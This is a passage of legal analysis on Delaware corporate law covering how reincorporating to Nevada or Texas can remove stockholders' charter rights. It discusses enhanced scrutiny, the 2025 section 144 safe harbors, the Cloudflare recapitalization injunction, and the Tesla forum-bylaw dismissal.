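Directors can also weaken stockholders' votes to keep their own positions, even when there is no controller and they have no financial conflict. According to the legal publisher CCH, Delaware courts had developed several overlapping tests for this. The Delaware Supreme Court combined them into one form of enhanced scrutiny in *Coster v. UIP Companies* (2023).

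UIP was a real estate company in Washington, D.C. After one of its three founders left, the other two each owned half, according to Richards, Layton & Finger (2024). One of them died, and his widow, Marion Coster, inherited his half. She and the surviving founder could not agree on a board, so she asked the Court of Chancery to appoint a custodian. The directors then sold a one-third stake to a longtime employee, which broke the deadlock and left Coster in the minority.

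Under the test in *Coster*, directors who interfere with an election or with voting rights in a contest for control must first identify a real threat to an important corporate interest. Their motives must be proper, not selfish or disloyal. Their response must be reasonable in relation to the threat, must not coerce stockholders or make their votes pointless, and must go no further than necessary. The UIP directors met this test because the court accepted that they wanted to keep the employee and protect the business from the damage a custodian might cause.

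Many reincorporations would have serious trouble meeting the last requirement. A company can nearly always keep its charter terms when it moves, so a good reason for moving rarely justifies deleting a voting right. Directors who left three Class B seats out of the new charter would need a separate justification, such as a deadlock that the seats had caused.

#### Whether a contest is necessary

The Supreme Court wrote the *Coster* test for contests over control, but many companies that reincorporate have no contest under way. In *Carroll v. Burstein*, the Court of Chancery declined to review election rules in the abstract. Duane Morris, a law firm, read the ruling to mean that a challenge usually requires an actual contest over the directors' seats. A stockholder who merely dislikes the new charter may therefore be unable to get enhanced scrutiny, at least until someone tries to use a right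 the charter removed.

That could be a strange result for a conversion, because by the time a contest begins, the company may have been incorporated in another state for years, and the new charter will already govern the election. One answer is to distinguish a rule that might someday hinder a candidate from the deletion of a right that certain people hold. The holders of the three Class B seats lose them at once, whether or not anyone is campaigning. A court that accepted this distinction could apply enhanced scrutiny to the deletion and still be reluctant to decide hypothetical disputes.

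#### Whether a stockholder vote rules it out

A harder obstacle to enhanced scrutiny is that stockholders must approve a conversion. *Williams* held that enhanced scrutiny applies only when a board acts alone. At least under that reasoning, directors take nothing from stockholders who freely approve weaker voting rights for themselves.

In *In re Edgio, Inc. Stockholders Litigation* (2023), the Delaware Court of Chancery took a narrower view of what a stockholder vote can achieve. Edgio, formerly Limelight Networks, issued shares to buy a business, and the seller became a large stockholder. The seller agreed, among other things, to vote for the board's nominees. Cleary Gottlieb's *Corwin Cleansing Denied In Action For Post-Closing Injunctive Relief Under Unocal* reports that stockholders voted overwhelmingly for the share issue a week before the deal closed. The directors argued that this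 vote entitled them to the business judgment rule.

Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn disagreed and held that such a vote does not stop stockholders from asking a court to block defensive measures. Sidley's *Chancery Cancels Corwin for Post-Close Claims for Injunctive Relief* reports her reasoning that the doctrine the directors relied on protects only against claims for damages after a deal closes, and that stockholders should be free to judge a deal's economic merits without giving up their objections to measures that come with it. Hogan Lovells' *Delaware court holds Corwin does not cleanse claims* adds that the directors denied facing any threat from investors, but the court did not accept this at that stage.

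*Edgio* gives limited help to a stockholder who objects to a reincorporation. Edgio's stockholders voted on issuing shares, and the voting agreement was part of the same deal. In a conversion, by contrast, the company can attach the new charter to the proposal, so the directors can argue that stockholders approved the document that removes their rights. A stockholder would reply that they had to accept or reject the whole package, so someone who wanted both the tax saving and the Class B seats could not vote for both.

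That reply is stronger when stockholders were pressured to vote yes. In *Lacos Land v. Arden Group* (1986), a company asked its stockholders to approve a class of high-vote stock that would give its chief executive control. He had indicated that he might otherwise oppose transactions that would benefit the company. The Court of Chancery blocked the plan because stockholders who vote under such a threat do not consent freely.

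Courts can also apply enhanced scrutiny to a controller's own vote, even when the board does nothing. In *In re Sears Hometown* (2024), controller Eddie Lampert used his votes to change the bylaws and remove two directors who supported a plan to liquidate the business. The Court of Chancery held that a controller who votes to change how the company is governed must act in good faith, for a proper purpose and by reasonable means. Lampert met that test because he sincerely believed that the liquidation would destroy value. A controller who uses 55% of the votes to approve a conversion in order to abolish a minority's board seats might fail it.

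A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance stockholders' returns against a stated public benefit and the interests of people its conduct affects. In *Drakes Landing Associates L.P. vs Tilden Park Capital Management L.P* (2026), the Delaware Court of Chancery concluded that directors selling such a company do not have to put price above all else. It suggested that a modified form of enhanced scrutiny might still apply to them, but did not decide the point because a separate statutory protection for these directors resolved the case. That protection would also be an obstacle for anyone challenging a move that dropped or weakened the stated benefit.

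### The Cloudflare injunction

In October 2026, Laster blocked Cloudflare's plan to issue a new class of stock. This is the most important recent ruling on a change in voting rights, although it does not involve a reincorporation.

Two of Cloudflare's co-founders, Matthew Prince and Michelle Zatlyn, control the company. Two individual stockholders sued separately on June 5, 2026. They allege that the founders could keep control with as little as 2% of the company and sell about $3.6 billion of the new Class C shares without losing any votes, according to Bloomberg Law's *Cloudflare’s Restructuring Draws Legal Challenges From Investors* (2026). One of the stockholders also claimed that Cloudflare's charter required a two-thirds vote for the change. The company said it had described the required vote correctly, according to Quartr's *Cloudflare (NET) Proxy filing summary*.

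Law360's *Cloudflare Investors Seek Block On Founder Control Plan* reports that Cloudflare defended the plan at an August hearing as a fair way to keep its longtime leaders engaged. The argument has some substance, because a founder who must hold a large block of stock to stay in charge may be tempted to leave or to sell the whole company, and other stockholders might prefer to let the founder sell some shares and stay. But the argument depends on the founders wanting continued control badly enough to affect their behavior, which makes it difficult to deny that they were getting a benefit.

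#### Why the committee's approval did not save the plan

Cloudflare had used a special committee of directors, and the 2025 amendments protect a conflicted transaction from injunctions and damages if such a committee properly approves it. *Cloudflare's appeal won't fix what's broken in Delaware's Chancery Court* (Tian, 2026), written by a critic, gives the fullest public account of how the ruling dealt with this protection. Laster accepted that the amendments applied, that the committee's members were independent and that they had not been negligent. Their process had "all the outward signs of diligent and careful effort".

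The committee must also act in good faith. Goodwin's *When the Safe Harbor Is Not Safe* (2026) explains that the court first interpreted the amended statute's conditions only in August, when it held that a board had allegedly failed to meet them in the sale of Whole Earth Brands. In Cloudflare's case, Laster found a reasonable chance that stockholders could prove the committee had acted "to appease the founders rather than advance the company's interests", in the words of Law360's *Del. Blocks Cloudflare Founder Control Recapitalization*. That finding is preliminary, not a finding after trial that the directors acted in bad faith.

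Laster inferred that the committee might have had a "controlled mindset", partly from the directors' use of Signal, a private messaging app, and the chief executive's reputation for a hot temper. The phrase comes from a 2011 case about Southern Peru Copper, whose special committee was independent on paper but negotiated a purchase from the controller without seriously considering whether to refuse it or look for alternatives.

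Laster asked whether the committee's approval qualified for the statute's protection, rather than choosing among the usual three standards. If the approval did not qualify, the founders would presumably have to prove that the plan was fair. Laster's decision to analyze the plan as a conflicted transaction is the part of the ruling most relevant to reincorporations, because it implies that keeping control benefited the founders even though other stockholders would keep their existing votes.

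#### The criticism and the appeal

Tian argues that Laster gave "good faith" a new and much wider meaning, and so undid the legislature's effort to make the law predictable. In a 2006 case about Disney, the Delaware Supreme Court had defined bad faith as a conscious disregard of one's responsibilities and held that gross negligence alone is not enough. In a 2009 case about the chemical company Lyondell, it required proof that directors had knowingly and completely failed to do their jobs. On this view, private messages and an executive's bad temper do not prove bad faith.

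The criticism of the evidence may well be right, though a 142-page opinion presumably rests on more than the facts a critic selects from it. The criticism of the legal test is less convincing, because *Disney* gave another example of bad faith, in which a fiduciary intentionally acts for a purpose other than advancing the company's interests. A committee that approves a plan to placate the founders, knowing that it does little for the company, fits that description quite closely, though it is hard to prove what the directors intended.

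Laster certified the case for an immediate appeal in early November. By November 19, Cloudflare had asked the Delaware Supreme Court to revive the plan in an expedited appeal. Cedar News' *Cloudflare Asks Top Delaware Court to Revive Stock Restructuring* (2026) describes the appeal as concerning allegations that Prince may have bullied the board. Case Western Reserve University's *Law's Alon-Beck said Cloudflare stock case points to corporate overhaul’s blind spots* (2026) reports that law professor Anat Alon-Beck said in July that the case could decide whether courts will keep overseeing transactions that entrench founders.

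Law360's *Catching Up With Delaware's Chancery Court* reports that Meta's investors sued in late October over a plan that they say would let Zuckerberg sell billions of dollars of shares without giving up control. The dispute concerns nonvoting shares like those Facebook proposed in 2016, and the court has set a January hearing, according to Law360.

### Could a company leave Delaware first?

Cloudflare's founders might have avoided this review if the company had moved to Nevada or Texas before proposing the new stock. The company would have converted first, keeping its charter terms unchanged so that nobody lost a vote, and created the nonvoting shares later under the new state's law.

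A court would probably review the first step, the reincorporation, under the business judgment rule if the company took it on a clear day. After *Gunderson*, that step would usually need only an ordinary majority vote, even if the charter required two thirds for the later amendment. Any challenge to the amendment would then concern the internal affairs of a Nevada or Texas company, and stockholders would have to rely on whatever protection that state offers.

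It is too late for Cloudflare to convert safely. Its plan is public, a lawsuit is pending, and a judge has found serious problems with the committee's approval. If the board approved a conversion now, stockholders could point to a specific transaction that the move would help, which the Tripadvisor plaintiffs could not do. Cloudflare would also remain the same legal entity after converting, so the injunction against it would not automatically lapse.

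The Trade Desk extended its founder's voting stock ten months after moving to Nevada, soon enough to raise suspicion. A founder who waits longer has a better chance of avoiding it. If a company moved in 2027 and first considered nonvoting shares in 2030, stockholders would have little evidence to connect the two. If the Supreme Court upholds the Cloudflare injunction, founders who expect to want such a plan will have a stronger reason to leave Delaware before they mention it to anyone.

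Stockholders could lose the same right in one step or two, but whether Delaware courts review the loss may depend heavily on how the new charter is drafted. If the new charter contains the nonvoting shares or omits a deadline, the loss is visible in the document, and Delaware fiduciary law applies to the directors' decision to approve it. If the company keeps the charter the same at first and changes it a few years later, Delaware courts may never review the change.

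### Likely standards by type of right

The table assumes that the company has not obtained an approval that cures a conflict. Only the first row reflects a direct holding about reincorporation. The others are inferences from cases about other transactions, and a court could reasonably disagree with any of them.

| What the move removes | Who usually gains | Likely standard | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
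| Stockholders' ability to sue over future breaches of duty | Directors and any controller | Business judgment rule on a clear day | Held in *Maffei* |
| A deadline that ends a controller's extra votes | The controller | Entire fairness | Inference from *Crane* |
| A two-thirds rule, where one holder is near a majority | That holder | Entire fairness if the holder is a controller and the gain is material | Inference from *Match* and *Crane*; *Williams* points the other way |
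| A two-thirds rule, where no one holds a large stake | Whoever can assemble a majority | Business judgment rule | Inference from *Maffei* and *Williams* |
| A class's board seats or veto, where a controller or at least half the board benefits | The controller or those directors | Entire fairness | Inference from *Guilbeau* |
| The same seats or veto, where no fiduciary benefits | The other stockholders | Business judgment rule, or enhanced scrutiny during a contest for control | Inference from *Maffei* and *Coster* |
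| The power of a majority to remove directors, because the new state's statute differs | The sitting directors | Business judgment rule outside a contest | Inference from *Maffei*, including its remarks on comity |
| A limit on the company's purposes or conduct | Often all stockholders, through higher profits | Business judgment rule, unless a fiduciary gets a separate benefit | Inference from *Maffei* |

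## Approvals that protect a conflicted move

Even if a stockholder shows that a controller gets a non-ratable benefit from a move, the company can avoid a trial over fairness if directors or stockholders with no stake in that benefit properly approved the move. Until 2025, a company with a controller needed approval from both groups. Either one is now enough for most transactions, which makes a move that takes away charter rights much easier to defend.

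### The MFW rule

Delaware courts used to give controllers little legal benefit for seeking approval. In *Weinberger v. UOP* (1983), where a parent company bought out its subsidiary's other stockholders, the Delaware Supreme Court wrote that Delaware had no "safe harbor" for divided loyalties. By 1994 it had held that approval by either an independent committee or a majority of the minority stockholders would shift the burden to the plaintiff to prove the deal unfair. This mostly helped defendants at trial, which they wanted to avoid.

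*Kahn v. M&F Worldwide* (2014), known as *MFW*, gave controllers a way to have a buyout reviewed under the business judgment rule. As the Delaware Supreme Court recounts in *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy Group LLC* (2026), the controller had to condition the buyout on approval by both a committee and the minority stockholders. The committee had to be independent, free to choose its own advisers and able to reject the buyout for good, and it had to negotiate the price with proper care. The minority's vote had to be informed and uncoerced.

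The two approvals guard against different risks. A committee can bargain over terms but may be too friendly with the controller. Public stockholders are less likely to have such ties, but they can only accept or reject the final terms. The controller also had to accept both conditions from the start. Otherwise, the controller could begin negotiating without a minority vote and then offer one in exchange for a better price.

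In *Match* (2024), the court extended the rule from buyouts to every transaction in which a controller gets a non-ratable benefit, and required every committee member to be independent. Laster had applied the same reasoning to Tripadvisor's move, writing that the case would have ended if both approvals had been set as conditions from the start. If the company had no controller, a fully informed stockholder vote would have been enough.

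### Section 144 since March 2025

The two-approval rule for all controller transactions lasted about a year, until Senate Bill 21 (Delaware General Assembly, *An Act To Amend Title 8 Of The Delaware Code*, 2025) became law on March 25, 2025, seven weeks after the *Maffei* ruling. Aiello, Neuwirth and colleagues (2025) explain in *Delaware Enacts Conflict Transaction Safe Harbors and Curbs Stockholder Inspection Rights* that the bill was meant to ease concerns about recent decisions and prevent a possible wave of reincorporations.

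#### Who counts as a controller

Under section 144 of the Delaware Code, a stockholder is a controller if it holds a majority of the votes in director elections, has the right to choose a majority of the board, or has at least a third of the votes and enough power over the company's management to be in the same position as a majority holder. The holdings of affiliates and associates count toward the voting thresholds.

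The earlier case law set no minimum stake for a controller, so a stockholder with a small stake could qualify by dominating the board, even for a single transaction. Now a founder and chief executive with 30% of the votes is not a controller, however much the directors defer to the founder, unless the founder can choose most of the board. Two co-founders with 20% each could still form a "control group" if they have an agreement or understanding that gives them joint control.

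#### Who counts as disinterested

A disinterested director is not a party to the transaction, has no material interest in it, and has no material relationship with anyone who does. At listed companies, but not private ones, the law presumes that a director is disinterested if the board has found that the director meets the stock exchange's independence rules with respect to both the company and the controller. A plaintiff can rebut the presumption only with "substantial and particularized facts". A controller's decision to nominate a director is not enough by itself.

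The first ruling on the amended section, *Ayers v. Foley* (June 2026), shows how strong the presumption is. According to A&O Shearman's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Applies Section 144 Heightened Independence Presumption* (2026), the case concerned a $50 million stock grant to a company's founder and chairman. The plaintiff pointed out that directors had served with the chairman on other boards and invested alongside him in sports teams. *Delaware’s First Read on the DGCL Section 144 Safe Harbor* (Bouchard, Darby and colleagues) reports that the Court of Chancery found these ties insufficient, reasoning that a plaintiff cannot meet the standard by accumulating trivial facts.

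#### Which approvals suffice

If a transaction benefits a controller but does not take the company private, section 144 bars injunctions and damages for breach of fiduciary duty when the company has obtained either of two approvals:

- **Committee approval.** The board gives a committee express authority to negotiate the transaction, or oversee the negotiations, and to reject it. The committee has at least two directors, all of whom the board has found to be disinterested, and its members know the material facts. A majority of its disinterested members approve in good faith and without gross negligence.
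- **Stockholder approval.** The transaction is conditional on a vote of the disinterested stockholders when the company submits it to them. A majority of the votes they cast are in favor, and the vote is informed and uncoerced.

Without either approval, the defendants are protected only if the transaction is fair to the company and its stockholders. Bouchard and colleagues say this test tracks entire fairness.

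| | After *Match* | Section 144 now |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals needed for full protection | Committee and minority vote | Either one, unless the deal takes the company private |
| When the minority vote must become a condition | At the outset | By the time the company submits the deal to stockholders |
| Effect of one dependent committee member | The committee's approval fails | The approval can still stand |
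| Minimum share of votes for a controller | None | One third, unless the holder can choose most of the board |

The new way of counting votes also helps companies. Micheletti, Parker and Rosenello (2026), in *New Day, New Rules*, note that minority approval used to require a majority of all the minority's shares. Suppose the minority holds 100 shares, of which 31 vote yes, 29 vote no and 40 do not vote. The vote would have failed under the old rule but passes under the new one, which counts only the votes cast. The conversion still needs a majority of all outstanding votes under section 266, so a company may have to count the same ballots in two ways at one stockholder meeting.

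The amendments also cover past transactions, but not lawsuits pending on or before February 17, 2025, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *A Guide for Boards Evaluating Conflicted Transactions Under the Amended Delaware Law* (2025). The *Gunderson* lawsuit over The Trade Desk's move was pending by then, so the older rule should govern it.

### The constitutional challenge

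Six weeks after the bill became law, Thomas Rutledge, a stockholder of the power company Clearway Energy, challenged it. He alleged that Clearway had overpaid its majority stockholder for an asset related to a wind project in Idaho. The price was $107 million when a committee approved the deal and $117 million when it closed. The deal closed in April 2024 without a vote by the minority stockholders (Delaware Court of Chancery, 2025). The defendants would probably have faced entire fairness review under *Match*, but the committee's approval might be enough to defeat the claim under the new law.

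Rutledge first argued that Delaware's constitution guarantees the Court of Chancery's power to grant equitable remedies, so the legislature could not bar them. He relied on a 1951 case in which a wife sued her husband for support. A statute had sent such cases exclusively to the Family Court, where the proceeding resembled a criminal prosecution and the wife could not appeal. The Supreme Court held that the legislature could not replace the Court of Chancery's remedy with an inadequate one.

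On February 27, 2026, the Delaware Supreme Court rejected the comparison. Senate Bill 21 leaves all claims in the Court of Chancery, which still decides whether an approval meets the statute's conditions. The Supreme Court saw the change as ordinary corporate legislation, like the statute that allows exculpation clauses. Rutledge conceded that a ruling in his favor would probably also overturn a 2001 precedent that deferred to the legislature on a simplified type of merger.

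The difference between removing a court's power and changing the law it applies means little to a stockholder who can get no remedy either way. But Rutledge's position would have put much existing corporate law in doubt, so the court's reluctance to accept it is understandable.

Rutledge also argued that he already owned his claim when the law took it away, because the deal closed before the legislature acted. The court answered that he could still sue, and that expecting the law to stay the same did not give him a property right. It added that even if he had such a right, the law was a reasonable way to pursue a legitimate aim.

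### Does section 144 cover a conversion?

A conversion is not a deal between the company and its controller, so section 144 covers it only if it meets the second half of the statute's definition, which includes any "act or transaction" that gives a controller "a financial or other benefit not shared" with stockholders generally. A move that removes the time limit on a founder's extra votes seems to qualify. This test is very close to the one for a non-ratable benefit, so a stockholder who proves such a benefit will usually have shown that section 144 covers the move too.

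The definition of a going-private transaction supports this reading. For companies whose stock is neither listed nor registered with federal regulators, the definition gives conversions, transfers, domestications and continuances as examples of controlling stockholder transactions, so the legislature evidently thought a conversion could be one.

For a private company, the statute treats a transaction as going private only when the other stockholders' shares are canceled or exchanged and the controller's are not. An ordinary reincorporation exchanges everyone's shares, so it would not need both approvals, but a conversion that the controller used to cash out everyone else would. For public companies, the statute borrows a federal definition of going private, which a move would not normally meet if the stock kept trading.

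Section 144 less clearly applies when only the directors benefit. The relevant subsection covers transactions "involving or between" a company and its directors, and a reincorporation is not obviously one of those. If the section does not apply, the older case law probably does. H2O's *DGCL § 144* (2026), a note in an online casebook, points out that nothing in the section makes it the only way to protect a conflicted transaction.

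### Tripadvisor under the new rule

The new law could not have applied to Tripadvisor's case, which began in April 2023. But suppose the company proposed the same move today and a stockholder showed that it gave Maffei a material, non-ratable benefit. Liberty TripAdvisor would be Tripadvisor's controller because it had a majority of the votes. At Liberty TripAdvisor, Maffei's 43% was above the one-third minimum, and his position as chairman and chief executive would probably give him the necessary power over management.

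Stockholder approval would have failed at both companies, where only 5.4% and 30.4% of the minority supported the moves. Liberty TripAdvisor's 30.4% might have been a majority of the votes cast, if that figure was a share of all the minority's votes and fewer than about 61% of them were cast. But neither company had made its move conditional on the minority's approval, so even a favorable vote would not have met the statute's terms.

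Eight of Tripadvisor's ten directors were not on Liberty TripAdvisor's board, and the company could have formed a committee of three of them with the power to reject the move. If the committee had approved the move in good faith and with reasonable care, that approval might have been enough on its own to protect it, even though nearly all the minority stockholders were opposed.

The main difficulty is that Nevada law would protect the committee members too. The statute defines a material interest to include a potential benefit and "the avoidance of a detriment", which fits protection from lawsuits well. If that protection is material to every director, the company can't form a disinterested committee. The defendants raised a similar problem with the older rule, telling the Delaware Supreme Court that "*MFW* does not afford a solution" if directors benefit from such a move.

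However, the protection creates a conflict only if it is valuable enough to impair a director's judgment, and at a listed company the plaintiff must show this with substantial and particularized facts. A general wish to avoid lawsuits probably wouldn't be enough. A director already facing a serious claim should stay off the committee if the move would weaken that claim. If most of the board is in that position, a stockholder vote is safer.

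The problem is smaller when a move removes a governance right, because the benefit often goes to the controller alone. Suppose a founder holds 55% of the votes and wants to move the company to another state under a charter that removes the 2030 expiration date for those votes. The founder can approve the conversion alone, and approval by a committee of independent directors can protect the move. *Match* also required the other stockholders' approval, but this is no longer necessary.

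### How approvals fail

A committee can fail because too few of its members are independent. Suppose a court finds that one member of a three-person committee depends on the founder. The approval stands if both of the others voted for the move, but not if one voted against it, because one out of two is not a majority. Even an independent committee must act in good faith, which Cloudflare's committee appeared not to do. In *Ayers*, by contrast, the committee hired an outside consultant, negotiated the chairman's award down and asked a second committee to review it.

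A committee that can only give advice does not qualify either, because the statute requires the power to reject. The statute also calls for negotiation, which in a reincorporation would mostly concern the new charter. The committee could insist that the charter keep a two-thirds rule or require a minority vote on future deals with the controller. A committee that never asked why the new charter omitted such protections would be easier to accuse of gross negligence.

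Weak disclosure can defeat both kinds of approval. A stockholder vote may not be informed if the proxy statement explains the tax savings in detail but leaves stockholders to discover a missing veto by comparing two charters. A committee must also know the material facts about the controller's interest, so its approval may not count if a controlling founder does not tell it about a plan to issue nonvoting shares after the move.

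The timing rules are less strict than they were under *MFW*, but a company that wants to rely on the minority's vote must still make the move conditional on the minority's approval when it asks stockholders to vote. Without that condition, a yes vote from most of the minority does not meet the terms for controller transactions.

Stockholders can still raise some objections after a flawless approval. Under Section 144, a stockholder can still seek an injunction if the company skipped a vote that the statute or charter requires. If a charter requires two thirds of the votes for a conversion and the company gets 60%, a committee's approval cannot replace the missing votes. Courts can also still block devices meant to prevent a change in control or in the board. For example, a court could apply enhanced scrutiny to a new charter that made directors much harder to remove during a contest for control.

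## Which court, which law and which remedy apply after the move

A stockholder who can show that no valid approval protects a move must still find a court that will hear the claim, and the move may have changed which court that is. Different laws may govern what directors did before and after the move, and a court may apply another state's law. For example, a Texas judge may have to decide under Delaware law whether directors were disloyal two years before their company became a Texas corporation.

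| Conduct | Governing law | Court |
|---|---|---|
| Before the conversion, including the decision to convert | Delaware | Delaware, unless a forum clause sends the case elsewhere |
| After the conversion | The new state | Usually the new state, under the company's forum clause |

### What section 266(e) preserves

Under section 266(e) of the Delaware Code, a conversion does not affect "any obligations or liabilities of the corporation incurred prior to such conversion", or anyone's personal liability incurred before then. Delaware law also continues to apply to matters that arose before the move, so it matters a great deal when the company incurred an obligation.

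Suppose a charter requires the minority stockholders to approve any large purchase from the controller. The company buys the controller's warehouse in March without asking them. In June it converts into a Nevada corporation under a charter that omits the requirement, and in October it buys the controller's aircraft business. The March purchase breached the old charter, and the move does not erase that liability. By October the requirement no longer bound the company, so buying the aircraft business was not a breach. Stockholders who object to that purchase can challenge the June decision to drop the requirement, or sue over the purchase under Nevada law.

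A duty can also be only partly due when the company converts. If a charter obliges the company to buy back preferred shares within 90 days of a request, and a holder makes the request a month before the conversion, the holder has a good argument that the company already owed the obligation. Delaware precedent gives this argument only modest support. In *Kidsco v. Dinsmore* (1995), the Court of Chancery said it was wrong to assume that stockholders have a vested right in the existing bylaws. It accepted that such a right "might arise in some circumstances", but found that the stockholder there had not yet met the bylaw's conditions.

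Stockholders might also rely on section 266(h), under which the company's "debts, liabilities and duties" remain attached to it after the conversion. Read literally, those duties could include the ones in the old charter. That reading would probably fail because it would make every old charter permanent. The statute lets a company adopt a new charter as part of the conversion, and Delaware courts treat charter and bylaw terms as open to change by the statute's procedures.

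### Why Tesla's stockholders lost their Delaware forum

Tesla announced on April 17, 2024 that it would ask its stockholders to approve a conversion to a Texas corporation. At the time, its bylaws required stockholders to bring derivative suits, meaning suits on the company's behalf, in Delaware. The bylaws it proposed for the new corporation would require stockholders to bring those suits in Texas, normally in the state's Business Court.

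Stockholders filed three derivative suits in Delaware on May 24, June 10 and June 13, the last of them hours before holders of 63% of Tesla's outstanding shares approved the move and the Texas forum bylaw. Between them, the plaintiffs alleged that Elon Musk had sold Tesla shares on inside information, taken a business opportunity from Tesla by founding the AI company xAI, and diverted microchips to xAI and Twitter.

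Vice Chancellor Bonnie David of the Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed all three suits in *In re Tesla, Inc. Derivative Litigation* on April 13, 2026. She did not decide whether Musk or the directors had done anything wrong.

The plaintiffs argued that the court should apply the bylaw that was in force when they sued. David replied that their main authorities concerned a federal statute on transfers between federal courts. Courts elsewhere, applying Delaware law, had enforced forum bylaws that companies adopted after a lawsuit began. In *Sanchez v. Robbins* (2024), a stockholder sued in California a month before the company's board voted to reincorporate from California to Delaware. The California court still enforced the Delaware-only forum bylaw that came with the move.

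The California court said judges can refuse to enforce a forum clause where the result would be unfair, in answer to the concern that a company could change the forum once it saw it was losing a case. Defendants must also object to the forum at the start of a case or lose the objection. Tesla's bylaw took effect before the defendants had appeared in court, so the parties had not yet litigated anything.

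The lawsuit over Musk's 2018 pay package shows how much the stage of a case matters. It had already gone through trial when Tesla proposed the move, and the plaintiffs feared that the defendants would use the move to Texas to escape the judgment. They asked the Court of Chancery to bar the defendants from litigating the case outside Delaware. Morris James' *Court of Chancery Denies Post-Trial Motions Seeking to Enjoin Tesla Defendants* reports that the court refused in May 2024. The Delaware courts kept the case anyway, and the Delaware Supreme Court decided it 18 months after the move.

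The plaintiffs in the three later suits also relied on section 266(e). They argued that Tesla had incurred an obligation to litigate in Delaware that the conversion could not affect. David held that this supposed obligation had always been subject to amendment, and that filing a complaint did not change that. Section 266(e) preserves the choice of law, whereas a forum bylaw only determines where stockholders may sue. Tesla conceded that Delaware law would govern the merits of claims about conduct before the move.

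Section 115 of the Delaware statute looked more promising for the plaintiffs, because it prohibits a corporation from closing Delaware's courts to claims about its internal affairs. David held that the section applies only to Delaware corporations, and Tesla was no longer one when it adopted the bylaw. The result is rather odd, because Tesla could not have adopted the Texas-only bylaw a day earlier, yet by adopting it together with the move it could send claims about its years as a Delaware corporation to Texas. The same formal approach let a bare majority replace The Trade Desk's charter in *Gunderson*.

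Finally, the plaintiffs argued that Tesla had misled stockholders about the move. David answered that a party can escape a forum clause only by attacking the clause itself, and nobody claimed that Tesla had misdescribed the clause's effect. Citing *Maffei*, she also refused to weigh Texas law against Delaware law. One plaintiff had signed a confidentiality agreement that required him to sue only in the Court of Chancery, but the agreement bound him for Tesla's benefit, so Tesla could waive it.

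Foley's *Delaware Chancery Rejects "Race to the Courthouse"* advises companies that a new forum clause may now apply to suits stockholders file after the company announces its move. A suit filed before the announcement would be harder to dismiss under such a clause, though *Sanchez* shows that it could still be dismissed. David also relied heavily on the stockholders' approval, which would carry less weight at a company where the controller cast most of the votes. The plaintiffs appealed to the Delaware Supreme Court on May 13, 2026, according to *Tesla Shareholders Appeal Suit Dismissal Tied To Texas Move* (Price, 2026).

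### Suing in Nevada

Nevada and Texas rewrote parts of their corporate law in 2025. Their legislatures hold regular sessions only in odd-numbered years, so the 2025 laws should still govern a company that moves to either state in late 2026.

Nevada's business judgment rule is part of its corporation statute. In Delaware, a plaintiff who rebuts the rule's presumption usually shifts the burden of proof to the defendants. In Nevada, according to the board papers that Laster quotes, the plaintiff must still prove intentional misconduct, fraud or a knowing violation of law.

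This limit applies to damages against individual directors and officers. It does not expressly prevent a court from blocking a transaction, so a stockholder who acts early may not have to prove what a director knew. Nevada also has its own version of enhanced scrutiny, which applies when directors resist a change of control by impeding stockholders' votes to elect or remove directors.

Nevada's 2025 amendments narrowed the duties of controlling stockholders. A controller must not use undue influence to induce directors or officers to breach their own duties in a transaction that gives the controller a material benefit other stockholders do not share. A stockholder must therefore prove a breach by a director or officer before a court can hold the controller liable. In Delaware, a controller can be liable for an unfair deal even if every director honestly thought it was fair.

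### Suing in Texas

Texas enacted a statutory business judgment rule in May 2025. It applies automatically to listed companies, and other corporations can opt in. Directors receive the usual presumptions and a further presumption that they obeyed the law and the company's governing documents. A plaintiff must rebut at least one of these presumptions and then prove a breach involving fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of law or an act beyond the company's legal powers (ultra vires).

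That last category could help stockholders whose charter limits what the company may do, because they might not need to prove that a director knew the act was wrong. But it helps only if the limit is still in the charter after the move.

The 3% minimum holding for derivative suits is often a bigger obstacle than the standard of liability. At a company worth $10 billion, a stockholder would need $300 million of stock to sue. Scarantino held 52 shares of The Trade Desk, far too few to meet the minimum. Texas also requires a stockholder to make a written demand on the company before bringing a derivative suit, and usually to wait 90 days, whereas Delaware excuses the demand if the directors could not consider it impartially.

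Together with the Tesla ruling, these rules can weaken claims that section 266(e) was meant to preserve. Delaware law may still govern whether the directors breached their duties, but a Texas court could treat the minimum holding as a rule about who may sue and apply it to claims that arose before the move. If so, a stockholder whose stake was below the minimum could not enforce even a strong claim.

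The minimum does not apply to a direct suit, in which stockholders complain of an injury to their own rights. A stockholder who has lost a vote, a board seat or a veto can usually sue directly, but a claim that the controller overpaid itself with the company's money is normally derivative. Stockholders challenging a move that removes governance rights can therefore sue more easily in Texas than those complaining of self-dealing, though a forum clause may cover both kinds of suit.

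### Benefit corporations in the new state

Nevada and Texas both allow public benefit corporations, but a company that moves there keeps that status only if its new charter chooses the form. Texas follows Delaware's balancing duty fairly closely. Nevada requires its benefit corporations to pursue a general public benefit and their directors to consider several groups' interests. A duty to consider is easier to satisfy than a duty to balance, since a director can consider the interests of employees or neighbors and then decide against them. In all three states, the right to enforce these duties is narrow and belongs mainly to stockholders.

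### Stopping a move before it takes effect

A challenger who objects to losing a charter right will usually want an injunction, a court order that stops the conversion, but courts grant these sparingly. The activist investor HoldCo praised the October 2025 merger agreement between the banks Comerica and Fifth Third, then sued in November to block the deal. Sidley's *Activist That Encouraged Merger Only To Change Its Mind Denied "Extraordinary Remedy"* (2026) explains that HoldCo had to show a colorable claim, a threat of irreparable harm and a balance of equities in its favor. More than 95% of the shares voted had supported the merger, and the court denied the injunction.

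Someone challenging a reincorporation should find the balance of equities easier to establish than someone challenging a merger. Delay can destroy a merger if the other party walks away, but a company that wants to move to Nevada can usually move next year. The agreed order put Tripadvisor's conversion on hold from 2023, and the company remained in Delaware for 22 months after its stockholders' vote before moving to Nevada. Such an order is a good result for a challenger, who gets the benefit of an injunction without proving irreparable harm.

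An injunction requires irreparable harm, which is harm that a later payment could not make good. Laster considered money an adequate remedy, so he could not enjoin Tripadvisor's move. He wrote that a controller may leave Delaware "on fair terms" and noted that the defendants had not tried to compensate anyone for the change.

National Law Review's *What Are The Damages?* (2024) sets out Laster's main measure of the loss, which is the company's value as a Delaware corporation minus its value as a Nevada corporation. This measure suits a right whose only purpose is to protect the value of the shares, but not a charter term that restrains the company from making money. Suppose a charter bars a chemical company from selling a profitable but dangerous product, and the new charter omits the bar. The share price might well rise. If it did, stockholders would have no loss under Laster's measure,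 even though an investor who had bargained for the bar would have lost it and people living near the factory would have lost more.

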